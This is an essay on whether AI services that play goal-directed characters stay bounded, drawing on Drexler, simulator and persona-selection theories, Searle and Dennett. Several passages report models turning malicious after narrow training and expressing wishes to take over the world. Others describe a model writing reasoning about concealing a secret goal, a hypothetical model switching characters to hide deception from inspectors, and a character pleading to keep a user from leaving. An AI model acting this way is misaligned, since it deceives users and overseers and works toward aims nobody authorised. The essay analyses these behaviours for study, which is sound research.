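# Whether an AI service that plays goal-directed characters stays bounded

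## What is a bounded AI service, and what does it mean for one to play a character?

An AI service is an AI system that performs a task for a client and delivers a limited result, using limited resources, in limited time. Translating a page is a service, and so is driving a passenger to an address. The idea comes from K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that highly capable AI could take the form of a large collection of services, rather than the single, mind-like agent people often pictured, acting on the world to achieve its own goal. Agents would be one product among others, and developers could choose whether to build them.

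Language models, the programs behind chatbots, don't fit this description neatly. A company can sell one as a service, and a customer can ask it to speak as a pirate, a jealous husband or a computer that refuses to be switched off. Such characters want things, make plans and argue when someone tries to stop them. Whether the service is still bounded while it plays them depends on what "bounded" means and which part of the arrangement it describes.

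### Drexler's definition and the case of translation

Drexler writes that services "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times" to a client, which may be a person or another program. In a summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as a system that does this for some task, and later writers tend to repeat his definition. Shah adds that a program that learned by trial and error to act toward a goal also counts, provided its task is episodic, meaning that nothing carries over from one run to the next. So a service can have a goal. One example is a chess program that plays to win and keeps no record of the game afterwards.

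Drexler's main example is machine translation. A perfect translator would need to know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of these. But the task would still be small. The system is a fixed function that takes a string of characters in one language and returns a string in another. Drexler points out that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and that more intelligence would not broaden that goal. Nobody had to write a formal specification of translation, because the training data, the measure of quality and the computing budget together define the task. Drexler writes that it is an open question which other tasks are like this.

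The limits matter to Drexler because of an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that agents with very different final goals would find the same subgoals useful, among them staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration but denies it for bounded ones. For example, a translation system that paused to secure its own power supply would be worse at translating.

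A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that the aim of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. An ordinary chess program is harmless because the clock limits its time and the computer it runs on limits its resources.

### Three kinds of limit

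It helps, then, to separate the limits that the word "bounded" runs together.

A limit on the task defines what the system should deliver and when it has done so. Translating a letter has such a limit, but an open-ended task like keeping someone company hardly does.

A limit on time and resources determines how long the system may run, how much computing, money or storage it may use, and whether anything carries over from one run to the next.

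A limit on effects specifies what the system may change in the world while it works. Drexler's short definition doesn't list this limit separately, though "bounded results" could be read to include it. He does include it elsewhere, when he writes that developers ordinarily limit an objective by its purpose, scope of action, allotted resources, and permissible side-effects.

A system can satisfy one of these limits but not another. An automated trading program might execute a single well-defined order in a fraction of a second and still seriously damage a market. Shah argues more generally that a world of services would still contain systems taking high-impact actions, where one wrong action could be catastrophic.

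Conversation is especially hard to fit within the task limit. Among the special risks of systems with human-like skills, Drexler lists the case of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with users and making conversations last as long as possible. Each reply was short and took little computation, but the objective behind the replies had no natural end.

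### How a language model produces a character

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, called its context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A base model is a language model trained only to make these predictions, usually on a vast body of human writing.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how little it takes to turn such a predictor into a conversational partner. A language school, for example, might want a partner that learners can practise haggling with.

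1. The school writes a prompt, which the learner never sees. It announces a conversation between a customer and Kemal, a carpet trader determined to sell his best carpet before the evening ferry takes the tourists home. A few sample lines show how Kemal talks.
2. The learner types a question about the price of the red carpet. Software adds it to the prompt, followed by Kemal's name and a colon, and passes the whole text to the model.
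3. The model computes probabilities for the next token. To invent some numbers, "Ah" might get 0.30, "For" 0.20 and "Nine" 0.05, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of others.
4. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, say "Ah", and appends it to the context.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end of the turn, or the reply reaches a maximum length. The software then shows the reply and waits for the learner.

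In symbols, if *c* is the context and *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ are the tokens of a reply, then

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

Every factor on the right depends on *c*, so a description of a speaker in *c* makes the things he would say more probable at each step and the things he would not say less probable. There is no separate code for Kemal. Drexler's report describes a similar predictive service, which takes an agent and a situation and returns the agent's predicted action. Drexler treats this service as a harmless fixed function. A model playing Kemal does nearly the same thing, except that a customer receives the prediction as Kemal's reply.

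By default the context is also the only memory a character has. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If you ask a chatbot to think of an object, question it, and then ask it to reveal the object, it names something that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that also fits, because it never settled on one at the start. Similarly, there is no fact about the lowest price Kemal would accept until a figure appears in the context. They note that this is easy to fix by having the model write a private note that the user does not see. Many current models do write out hidden working before they answer, and this can contain a character's plan as well as its secrets.

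The prompt also doesn't fully determine the role. As a conversation grows, it adds to the opening description and can overwrite it, so a user may lead the character, deliberately or not, into a role the designers never intended. For example, if a learner keeps asking Kemal about his debts, the service may start playing him as a desperate man.

Developers rarely release a commercial chatbot without first putting its base model through post-training. This further training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, a chatbot playing Kemal has the assistant as its default character and Kemal as an additional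 role on top of it.

### A trader who will not let the customer leave

A lesson might go like this. Kemal asks nine hundred for the red carpet, and the learner says it won't fit in her suitcase. "Then I post it to your house," he answers, "and you carry only the tea I am pouring you." She says she has only four hundred. Kemal puts the red carpet away without complaint and unrolls a smaller one for four hundred and twenty. Finally, she types that the lesson is over and she is closing the app. Kemal replies, "Closing? Sit, sit. Five minutes, and you will hear the price I give my sister."

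This behaviour is goal-directed in the sense that the character keeps working toward an outcome when the obstacles change. He finds another approach when the suitcase rules one out, and he offers a different carpet when the red one is over budget. He has a plan of sorts, with tea first and the family price saved for the end, and he objects to being stopped.

Meanwhile, the service has returned four short pieces of text. The loop stops when the learner closes the app, and the next learner starts with a fresh context that contains nothing from this conversation. The lesson has stayed within its task and used very little computing, and its direct effect is some words on a screen.

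Even here, a plea made within the story could change how a real person spends her evening, because the learner might stay the five minutes. A school that charged by the minute would have some reason to welcome the plea.

### The model, the character and the deployed system

In this example, the model, the character and the deployed system could each be bounded or unbounded, and much of the disagreement about role-playing AI comes from confusing them. The model is the function that turns a context into probabilities. The character is the speaker that the text portrays. The deployed system is the model plus the software that feeds it text, stores memory, sets limits and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is model output that the software executes, for instance by sending an email or running a program, instead of just displaying it.

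In the seminar talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly distinguishes the abstract model, the copy running on particular hardware, and a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He argues that users talk to the virtual entity. People also dispute whether a character's goals are in any sense the model's own, but the three levels are useful either way.

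For the haggling lesson, the levels and the limits combine like this:

| | Task | Time and resources | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Predict the next token of any text whatever | A limited computation for each token | None until software uses the output |
| Character (Kemal) | Sell a carpet | Until the evening ferry leaves | A sale, inside the story |
| Deployed system | Give practice in haggling | One lesson, with a cap on the length of replies | Text on the learner's screen |

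As the top row shows, saying that a language model "only predicts text" does little to settle whether a service is bounded. This is true of every model described here, and it would still be true if software carried out every word the model predicted.

The other two rows can vary independently. If the school replaced Kemal with a sorcerer who wants to live for ever and rule the coast, the character's aims would no longer have limits, but the system's limits would not change. If the school instead kept Kemal and gave the system an email account, a payment link and a file of notes that carries over between lessons, his ambition would still be modest. But the system could then write to the learner after the lesson and take her money.

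Stored notes are also relevant to a weakness Shah found in Drexler's argument. Drexler relies on developers being able to freeze an AI system after training, so that it performs without learning. Shah replied that the usual worry is about systems that learn or plan while in use, and that a frozen system might still do so if it had access to an external memory. A language model with a long context and a file of notes comes close to that description, even though the model itself doesn't change from day to day.

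### The question in these terms

An operator might deploy a system with all three kinds of limits: a task with an end, an allotment of time and resources, and a range of permitted effects. The system's model might then produce a goal-directed character whose portrayed aims go beyond some of those limits. Does the system still stop when the task is done, stay within its allotment, and change only what it has permission to change?

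Under this framing, a character's boasts do not count against the service, since a sorcerer can announce the conquest of the coast in a bounded reply. Even a modest aim, such as selling one carpet, can count against it if the system oversteps its permissions to achieve that aim. The service fails to stay bounded only if the portrayed aim affects the system's conduct, which could happen in three ways. The aim might have become a lasting disposition of the model, present in every context. The software might carry out tool calls that serve the aim. Or a person might read the character's words and act on them.

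## Do a character's goals belong to the model that produces it?

The school's model can play Kemal in one lesson and a tourist determined to keep her money in the next. It can also write both sides of the same quarrel. It would be odd to say that the model itself wants to sell carpets, and AI safety researchers developed an argument in 2022 that explains why. In their account, a base model is a simulator, a general rule for continuing text. It has no goals itself, though the characters it produces can have them.

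This is largely convincing as an account of base models, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a character's goal can steer a conversation without belonging to the model.

### The simulator argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training scores a base model on how well it predicts text that already exists, and never on what its output brings about.
2. Training therefore gives the model no reason to favour one outcome in the world over another.
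3. The same weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) continue characters with opposed goals, and do so equally readily.
4. A model with a goal of its own would lean toward that goal whoever was speaking.
5. So the goals that appear in the output belong to the characters.

The claim about training has the firmest support. Developers give the model a passage that somebody has already written, and at each position the model assigns a probability to the token that in fact came next. The penalty, or loss, at position *t* is

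loss = −log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁).

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the true token a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.05 gets a penalty of 3.0. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. The formula has no term for what a reader did next. The model's own guesses never enter the passage, so it can't learn to write things that lead to lower penalties later. By contrast, when a chess program learns from wins and losses, its moves affect which positions it meets later, and training strengthens the moves that led to a win.

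A base model can reuse what it computes at one word when it predicts later words, so training also shapes that computation to help with those later predictions. The summary people sometimes give, that a base model learns only to get the next token right, is therefore a little too simple. But the later words are fixed too, so no output of the model can make them easier to predict.

Anyone can check the claim about opposed goals by asking for a story about a burglar and a detective. The same weights produce both the burglar's plan and the detective's discovery of it. A burglar who has boasted for three pages will probably go to prison, because such stories tend to end that way and the model gives a high probability to the sentence in which he is caught.

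Describing the model as an agent with one constant goal, to predict text or to play its parts well, creates expectations that nothing in its training supports. An agent with that goal might steer conversations toward dull, repetitive text that is easy to predict. It might also try to improve itself, or to avoid being switched off so that it could go on predicting. Training on existing text rewards none of these behaviors.

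All of this shows that training doesn't push the model to have goals of its own, which is weaker than showing that it has none. The argument depends on the assumption that a model learns only the disposition that training scored. A network might pick up another tendency by accident, and a low loss wouldn't rule that out.

### The comparison with physical law

Supporters of the argument compare the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a fox and the hare it is chasing, but the laws don't want the hare to be caught or to escape. Wanting is a feature of particular arrangements of matter, such as foxes. On this view, a goal is similarly a feature of a particular text, and the model is the rule that governs how the text continues.

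This comparison comes with a general thesis that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to its own. The thesis follows from Bostrom's argument that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and from the claim that all such agents are predictable in principle. A good enough predictor could therefore portray any of them. Even a better predictor has to portray weak agents as weak, so to continue a nervous beginner's chess game, it has to blunder where the beginner would.

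The model has no stake in Kemal's success or in his customer's welfare, and for anyone running a service the first is good news and the second is bad. If the prompt called for a swindler, the prediction objective would not favour a kinder character.

The comparison is weaker for knowledge and skill. The laws of physics contain no information about carpets, whereas what Kemal says about knots and dyes depends on information stored in the model's weights during training. The model may also do work that no character or author does. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list probably started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right receives the product first, so to predict what follows it would have to find the factors, which is hard and which the page's author probably didn't have to do.

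So a character's abilities belong to the base model, which means a character can be very capable without having much of a story behind it. This doesn't undermine the claim about goals, since the model would have found the factors only to fill in the next tokens.

### Role-play without a player

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds reach a similar view by asking how to describe chatbots that seem to believe and want things without crediting them with human minds. They suggest saying that the chatbot plays someone who believes and wants things. "Kemal wants to sell the carpet" is then a statement about a character, like "Hamlet wants revenge".

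"Role play with large language models" describes a model as more like an improviser than an actor who studies the part beforehand, because the model commits to no single character in advance. The paper then compares it, more exactly, to a simulator that keeps many possible characters in play and narrows them down as the text grows. It calls this a superposition of simulacra (characters), meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far.

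Their evidence is the game of twenty questions, in which regenerating the chatbot's last reply can change the object it reveals. If its answers so far fit a fork, a whisk and a tin opener, it may name the whisk the first time and the tin opener the second. A person who had chosen a whisk at the start couldn't honestly do that.

If the object changes, nothing had settled it beforehand. If it stays the same, that doesn't show it was settled beforehand, because the earlier answers may have left only one good candidate, or the operator may have set the software to always pick the most likely token.

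Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, makes the idea of a narrowing distribution precise. Let *z* be a possible character, *c* the context and *w* the next thing said. Then

P(*z* | *c*, *w*) = P(*w* | *c*, *z*) × P(*z* | *c*) / P(*w* | *c*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text so far implies a probability of 0.8 that Kemal is honest and 0.2 that he is a cheat, and that the red carpet is a year old according to the prompt. Kemal now tells the learner that it is a hundred years old. If an honest Kemal would say this 2 times in 100 and a cheat 40 times in 100, the probability that he is a cheat rises from 0.2 to 0.08/0.096, or about 0.83. The model will then mostly write him as a cheat. A single unlucky random choice of words can therefore give a character an aim that he keeps for the rest of the conversation. The formula describes behaviour,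 and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its candidate characters internally.

They do insist that there is nobody behind the characters. In their view, when users coax a chatbot into threats or abuse, the episode shows only that a model trained on the whole record of human behaviour can support unpleasant characters. It doesn't reveal the model's authentic voice, because the model has none, and the characters don't serve any private agenda of the model's. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", and that the simulator has no goals of its own, not even simulated ones.

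This is persuasive about base models as a class, but the twenty-questions test doesn't show that a character's goals are as unsettled as the chatbot's secret object. The object is open because nothing in the conversation mentions it, whereas Kemal's aim is in the prompt, which makes it about as fixed as anything about him for the length of the lesson. If the learner had the service produce his reply again ten times, his lowest price and the next carpet he unrolled would probably vary, but in nearly every version he would still be trying to sell her a carpet.

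Shanahan and colleagues describe a way to detect a character's aims from outside. If a chatbot is making something up, its answers vary widely when someone regenerates them. If it is repeating an outdated fact, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final names France as the champions, its answers hardly vary. A chatbot playing a deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation, so they suggest comparing conversations. Their example is a chatbot that a crook has prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. To play its part well, it has to lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester who posed as each buyer in turn could expose the deception.

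They present this as a way to tell which role the chatbot is playing. But if its lies vary with what each buyer doesn't know, that is also good evidence that something is steering toward a sale. The test works the same whether we call that something the dealer's intention or a portrayal of one.

Shanahan also leaves his position open to change for future systems. In *Large Language Models*, a summary of his work, he writes that the obstacles to saying a model literally has beliefs aren't inherent, and that overcoming them would gradually make such talk legitimate. Until then, he recommends caution in how we talk about these systems.

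### From playing an agent to being one

In an essay on what he calls open agencies, where separate systems propose, criticise and carry out plans, Drexler agrees that large language models are not goal-seeking agents. They generate varied outputs in response to prompts, and people discard most of these outputs. But he adds that such models "can readily simulate — hence actualize — a wide range of personas that act as agents". On this view, a model that plays a goal-pursuing system becomes one for as long as it plays the part. He mentions simulated characters that threatened people they took for enemies, and others that talked of conquering the world after a prompt about a struggle between AI and humanity.

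The comparison with physics supports him here. A hare still has to run even though the laws of motion are indifferent to whether it escapes. If characters stand to the model as animals stand to physics, the model's indifference is no reason to think their pursuits are unreal. Shanahan and colleagues come close to this view when they remark that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once a chatbot can affect the world through a user or email.

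The word "hence" still needs support, because simulating an activity doesn't always mean carrying it out. A flight simulator, for example, doesn't transport anyone. The step from "the model simulates an agent" to "there is now an agent" assumes that simulating the pursuit of a goal well enough means actually pursuing it.

### Storms, sums and chess

The best-known argument against this kind of inference comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rule book for matching symbols. By following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, and concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

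Near the end of the article, he argues that expecting understanding from a simulation of understanding confuses simulation with duplication. He points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, a simulation of a large fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulation of lactation to produce milk.

But in the same article, Searle says that his desk adding machine has calculating capacities but no intentionality, his term for the way beliefs and desires are about things. He doesn't say that it only simulates calculating. If you add up a bill on it, you get the total. Similarly, a computer that imitates a strong chess player move for move beats real opponents in real games, and if its moves stop being legal, it has stopped playing chess.

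The difference lies in what counts as an instance of each thing. Rain has to be water and milk has to have the right chemistry, but a sum or a chess game only has to follow a certain pattern, whatever produces it. A base model that continues a grandmaster's game therefore plays grandmaster chess, to the extent that its predictions are good, and one that continues a beginner's game plays real but bad chess.

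Haggling with a character is partly fictional and partly real. Kemal's red carpet is like the rainstorm, since nobody can walk on it and its sale moves no money. But his offers are offers of a kind, because the learner has to answer them, and his plea for five more minutes is a real attempt at persuasion, because it may persuade her. Plans are like chess in that they can be real even within a fiction, so a burglar's scheme in a novel may be usable outside it.

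Searle's treatment of robots fits this division. Some critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails. He answered that the robot would still have no intentional states and would move only because of its wiring and program. That may be right, but he doesn't dispute that the robot could hammer nails. If his argument works, it shows that a program alone doesn't give a character desires in the full sense in which people have them. The character's behaviour could still keep moving toward an outcome, which is all "goal-directed" means here.

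His argument also gives less help to the simulator view than one might expect. Another objection he considers is that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rule book and the scraps of paper. Assigning goals to the character instead of the model is a similar move, because it credits a mental state to something other than the mechanism that does the work. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and there would still be no understanding anywhere in him. By the same reasoning Kemal would have no real desires, and neither would the model. Any appearance of them would be in the minds of the school and the learner. Someone who relies on Searle to show that the model wants nothing therefore can't go on to say that the wanting belongs to Kemal, except as a manner of speaking. (Whether a character could be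 conscious, which is the subject of *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, is a further question, and the limits of a service don't depend on it.)

### Predicting a character by what he wants

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the practical way to play against a chess computer is to ignore its circuits and program and ask what a rational player who wanted to win would do. He called this taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that a thing has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them, then seeing whether your predictions come true. At that stage he was careful not to claim that the machine really had beliefs. He later argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

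The intentional stance works well on Kemal. Someone who knows only that he wants to sell a carpet before the ferry leaves could guess that he would offer to post it when the learner mentioned her suitcase. But no single desire predicts what the same weights will produce for the carpet school, a tax office and a writer of ghost stories, so the stance works badly on the model as a whole. Dennett's approach therefore assigns the goals to the character, as the simulator argument did, without requiring an answer to whether anyone is conscious.

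It also shows when a character's stated goal doesn't guide his behaviour. Suppose the prompt had made Kemal a figure of farce who ruins every deal at the last moment. He would still say he wanted to sell, but "he wants to sell" would predict his behaviour worse than "he will find a way to spoil the deal", because the model would be continuing a farce in which he always fails. One has to put obstacles in a character's way to find out whether he pursues the goal he announces.

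This usefully corrects Drexler's inference. Playing an agent amounts to being one only when the text the model continues portrays a competent agent whose efforts the story doesn't undermine. Many prompts meet this condition, including any that asks for an expert who gets things done.

### One conversation and all conversations

The simulator argument denies that there is any goal the model pursues in every context. It is easy to slide from there to the claim that no goal is at work in the context at hand. If *G* ranges over goals and *c* over contexts, the argument supports

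there is no *G* such that, for every *c*, the model pursues *G* in *c*.

That is compatible with

for some *c*, there is a *G* such that the model pursues *G* in *c*.

A model could produce a character with some goal in every context and still have no goal of its own. Similarly, a person can lose to a laptop at chess this evening and at draughts tomorrow, though the laptop has no favourite game.

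In the haggling lesson, Kemal's goal belongs to the conversation the service is running, not to the model in the way that its knowledge of English does. The prompt states his aim, the growing conversation records what he has tried so far, and the model continues both as a determined trader would. Changing the prompt removes the aim even if the model stays the same, and the prompt does nothing without the model. The goal therefore lasts only as long as the two run together in a loop, but during that time it can influence what the service produces.

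That answer holds for base models, which both the simulator argument and the role-play account were about. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how later training affects their account, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. They have reason to be cautious, because reinforcement learning scores answers the model itself produced, so the claim that training never rewards what the output achieves no longer holds. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make one character, the assistant, appear in almost every context.

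## Does training a model to play one assistant give it lasting goals?

Kemal's aim disappears when the school changes the prompt. But the model plays the assistant by default, so any goal the assistant has could be present in every new conversation. The simulator argument gave no reason to expect a base model to pursue the same goal in every context, but a model trained at length to play one character might have acquired such a goal.

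Evidence suggests that post-training leaves lasting tendencies in a model, some of which look like preferences. There is much less evidence that it leaves a lasting goal, meaning an outcome the model works toward across contexts. Researchers disagree about whether such a goal would belong to the assistant or to something outside it.

### From predicting text to earning a score

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt *x* with some text *y*, a scoring rule gives the answer a number *R*(*x*, *y*), and training adjusts the weights to raise the average score

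J = Σ P(*y* | *x*) × *R*(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over all possible answers and P(*y* | *x*) is the model's own probability of writing *y*.

How strongly training favours goal-directed behaviour depends on what is scored. If single replies are scored, training favours replies that look good to the judge. If the model works on a program for hours and scores only when the program passes its tests, training favours any series of steps that leads to a pass, including ways around obstacles.

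Rewarding a model for pursuing a goal doesn't determine whether the model becomes an agent itself or portrays a character who is good at the job, since either could earn high scores.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think that a model's portrayal of a character explains most of what a chatbot does. They don't claim that the main idea is new. In their theory, a model learns characters during pre-training, when it is first trained to predict text. These include many possible versions of an AI assistant, some helpful and others rude or manipulative. Post-training then gives the model evidence about which version is the right one.

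When training rewards an answer, it makes the versions of the assistant likely to give that answer more probable, just as one unlucky remark made Kemal more likely to be a cheat. The remark's influence ended with the lesson because it was only in the context. Training changes the weights, so every later conversation starts from the changed probabilities.

To predict a chatbot's behaviour, one should ask what the assistant would do, given the kind of character training has made it. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, even if it is risky to attribute them to the underlying model.

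The theory allows the assistant to differ between conversations, because training leaves a range of possible assistants and the context narrows it further. For example, a user can paste in a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant grants every harmful request, and the model may then grant the next one. According to the theory, the pasted exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies. So the context can override even a lasting disposition for as long as the conversation runs.

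### What narrow training does to the rest of a character

The best evidence for the theory comes from training that changes much more of a model's behavior than intended. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues review, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to put security flaws into its answers to simple programming requests. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. In another, they trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states.

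The theory explains both results in the same way. Someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be living in an earlier era. Training a model on either behaviour therefore makes it more likely to take on the whole character that the behaviour suggests.

Researchers have also found that training on the insecure code doesn't make the model broadly malicious if the training prompts openly ask for flawed code. This strongly supports the theory, because the code is the same and the new prompts change only what it implies about whoever wrote it.

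A sceptic could object that the theory would also have fit the opposite result. Careless programmers, not saboteurs, write most insecure code. If the model had stayed friendly, a supporter could have said it had learned to play a careless but well-meaning programmer.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests that the objection is only partly right. Suppose a careless assistant is initially 1,000 times as probable as a malicious one, and the careless one leaves a flaw in half its answers while the malicious one leaves a flaw in all of them. One flawed answer doubles the odds of malice, to 2 to 1,000. Ten flawed answers in a row multiply the initial odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two assistants about equally probable. An unbroken run of flaws is therefore evidence of malice even if carelessness is much more common. The calculation would be more convincing, though, if supporters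 had made it before anyone ran the experiment.

The same arithmetic also implies that a model trained on thousands of flawed examples should be malicious nearly all the time, but such models still give mostly ordinary answers. Marks and colleagues accept that the strictest form of the idea, in which training only updates probabilities over characters, is probably too strong.

Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training. They found a pattern of internal activity that controlled much of the malice. Strengthening the pattern made the models behave worse, and suppressing it made them behave better. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training had apparently strengthened something the model already used to portray villains.

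Lu and colleagues found a similar continuity for the assistant itself. One direction in a model's internal activity separates the assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to pick out helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model along this direction, away from the assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to find continuity more often than it occurs.

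The chatbots' own remarks are weaker evidence. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In a separate test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the phrase with making paperclips, the standard example of a runaway AI's goal. Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded making paperclips. The model instead supplied the goal that an AI in a story would have. A character can therefore state a goal, and even plan to conceal it, when the goal did not exist before that context and does not last beyond it.

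### Could there be an agent besides the assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the chatbot could still surprise someone who fully understood the assistant. At one extreme of the views they describe, the model is a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the assistant as a mask and has alien goals of its own. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own, before or after post-training.

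An intermediate possibility, and a worrying one for a bounded service, is that the model has a lasting goal that affects which character it plays. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that a particular user likes. Its choice of character would help prolong the conversation even if none of the characters cared how long it lasted. XiaoIce's objective of long conversations could survive any change of character in this way.

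The same could happen with deception. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. In the second case, an inspector who examined each character separately would find no liar.

There are two main reasons to think that most of the agency is the assistant's. First, a base model can already portray people pursuing goals, so reusing this ability is a simple way to score well in post-training. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones to many uses instead of growing new limbs. Second, post-training may teach models little that is new, though the evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers,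 while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

Tests outside the chat format are also evidence against the idea that the assistant's role hides a model with goals of its own. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and wrote the rest of the file, much as a base model would. Hidden goals might have shown up in such tests, but normally none do.

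The opposing view is that enough reinforcement learning makes the model itself an agent. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character to draw on. Silver and colleagues (2017) showed this with networks that started from random weights, were trained on no human games and became superhuman at chess and Go.

For a language model, the argument is that long training on difficult tasks rewards gathering information, acquiring resources and impressing whoever gives the score, because these are useful in almost all such tasks. The assistant might at first do these things in order to be helpful. But working out each time why they help takes effort and sometimes gets in the way. Training may therefore favour a model that does them without this reasoning, in which case they would have become goals in themselves.

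People who argue this way may think that the assistant itself changes until it no longer resembles any character in the pre-training text, and that distinguishing it from the model then makes little sense. They don't have to believe in a second agent behind the assistant. The comparison with forelimbs doesn't rule this out, since a bat's wing is very unlike the limb it evolved from. Knowing where a model's agency came from doesn't help us much to predict what years of heavier training will turn it into.

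Marks and colleagues concede that much more post-training would leave more room for agency that belongs to no character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their theory didn't seem to them to become a worse guide, though they didn't measure this.

A habit of acquiring resources would be in the weights whether it belonged to a changed assistant or to the model itself, so it would return in every conversation either way. The dispute matters more for what happens when the model plays another character, such as Kemal. Playing Kemal should at least weaken the habit if it belongs to the assistant, but Kemal would probably have it too if it belongs to the model.

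### The coin that favours the assistant

Marks and colleagues tested whether the assistant's preferences affect what the model writes for other speakers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks for the assistant. If the coin lands heads, the assistant must calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of the tasks the model most prefers. If it lands tails, the assistant must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of the tasks the model least prefers. The text stops during the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time.

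A model might give "heads" a higher probability whatever the tasks are, so the researchers also ran versions with the tasks swapped. They paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred tasks, using both assignments of heads and tails, for a total of 50 versions. For each version, they compared the probabilities of the two outcomes and ignored any other continuation. The post-trained model gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome the assistant would prefer, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50 percent.

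So post-training had changed how the model wrote the user's part, although the training concentrates on the assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues consider three explanations:

- The model itself may have taken on preferences that match the assistant's.
- It may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant would want.
- The assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, including other characters' lines, without there being any other agent.

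They take the result as evidence against the view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text. They don't think it shows which of the three explanations is correct, and that seems right. It does show that the assistant's preferences extend beyond the assistant's turn, which one wouldn't expect of a base model based on the simulator argument.

Such a preference is not necessarily a goal, and this experiment has no obstacles that would test for one. The experiment could be extended by having the user announce that the coin came up tails and then letting the model continue the user's lines. If the user kept finding reasons to toss again, such as the coin having rolled under the sofa, something would be steering toward the dice problem. If the user accepted the result, the original effect would look more like optimism. The model's preference can't affect a coin that a real person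 tosses, but it could matter where software lets the model write several parts or report what happened in the world.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the start of a list of instructions for producing anthrax, it always changes the subject, even outside a conversation. This disposition is lasting and useful, but it doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal, because a model can avoid a topic without trying to bring anything about.

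### How steadily does a model pursue the goal it is given?

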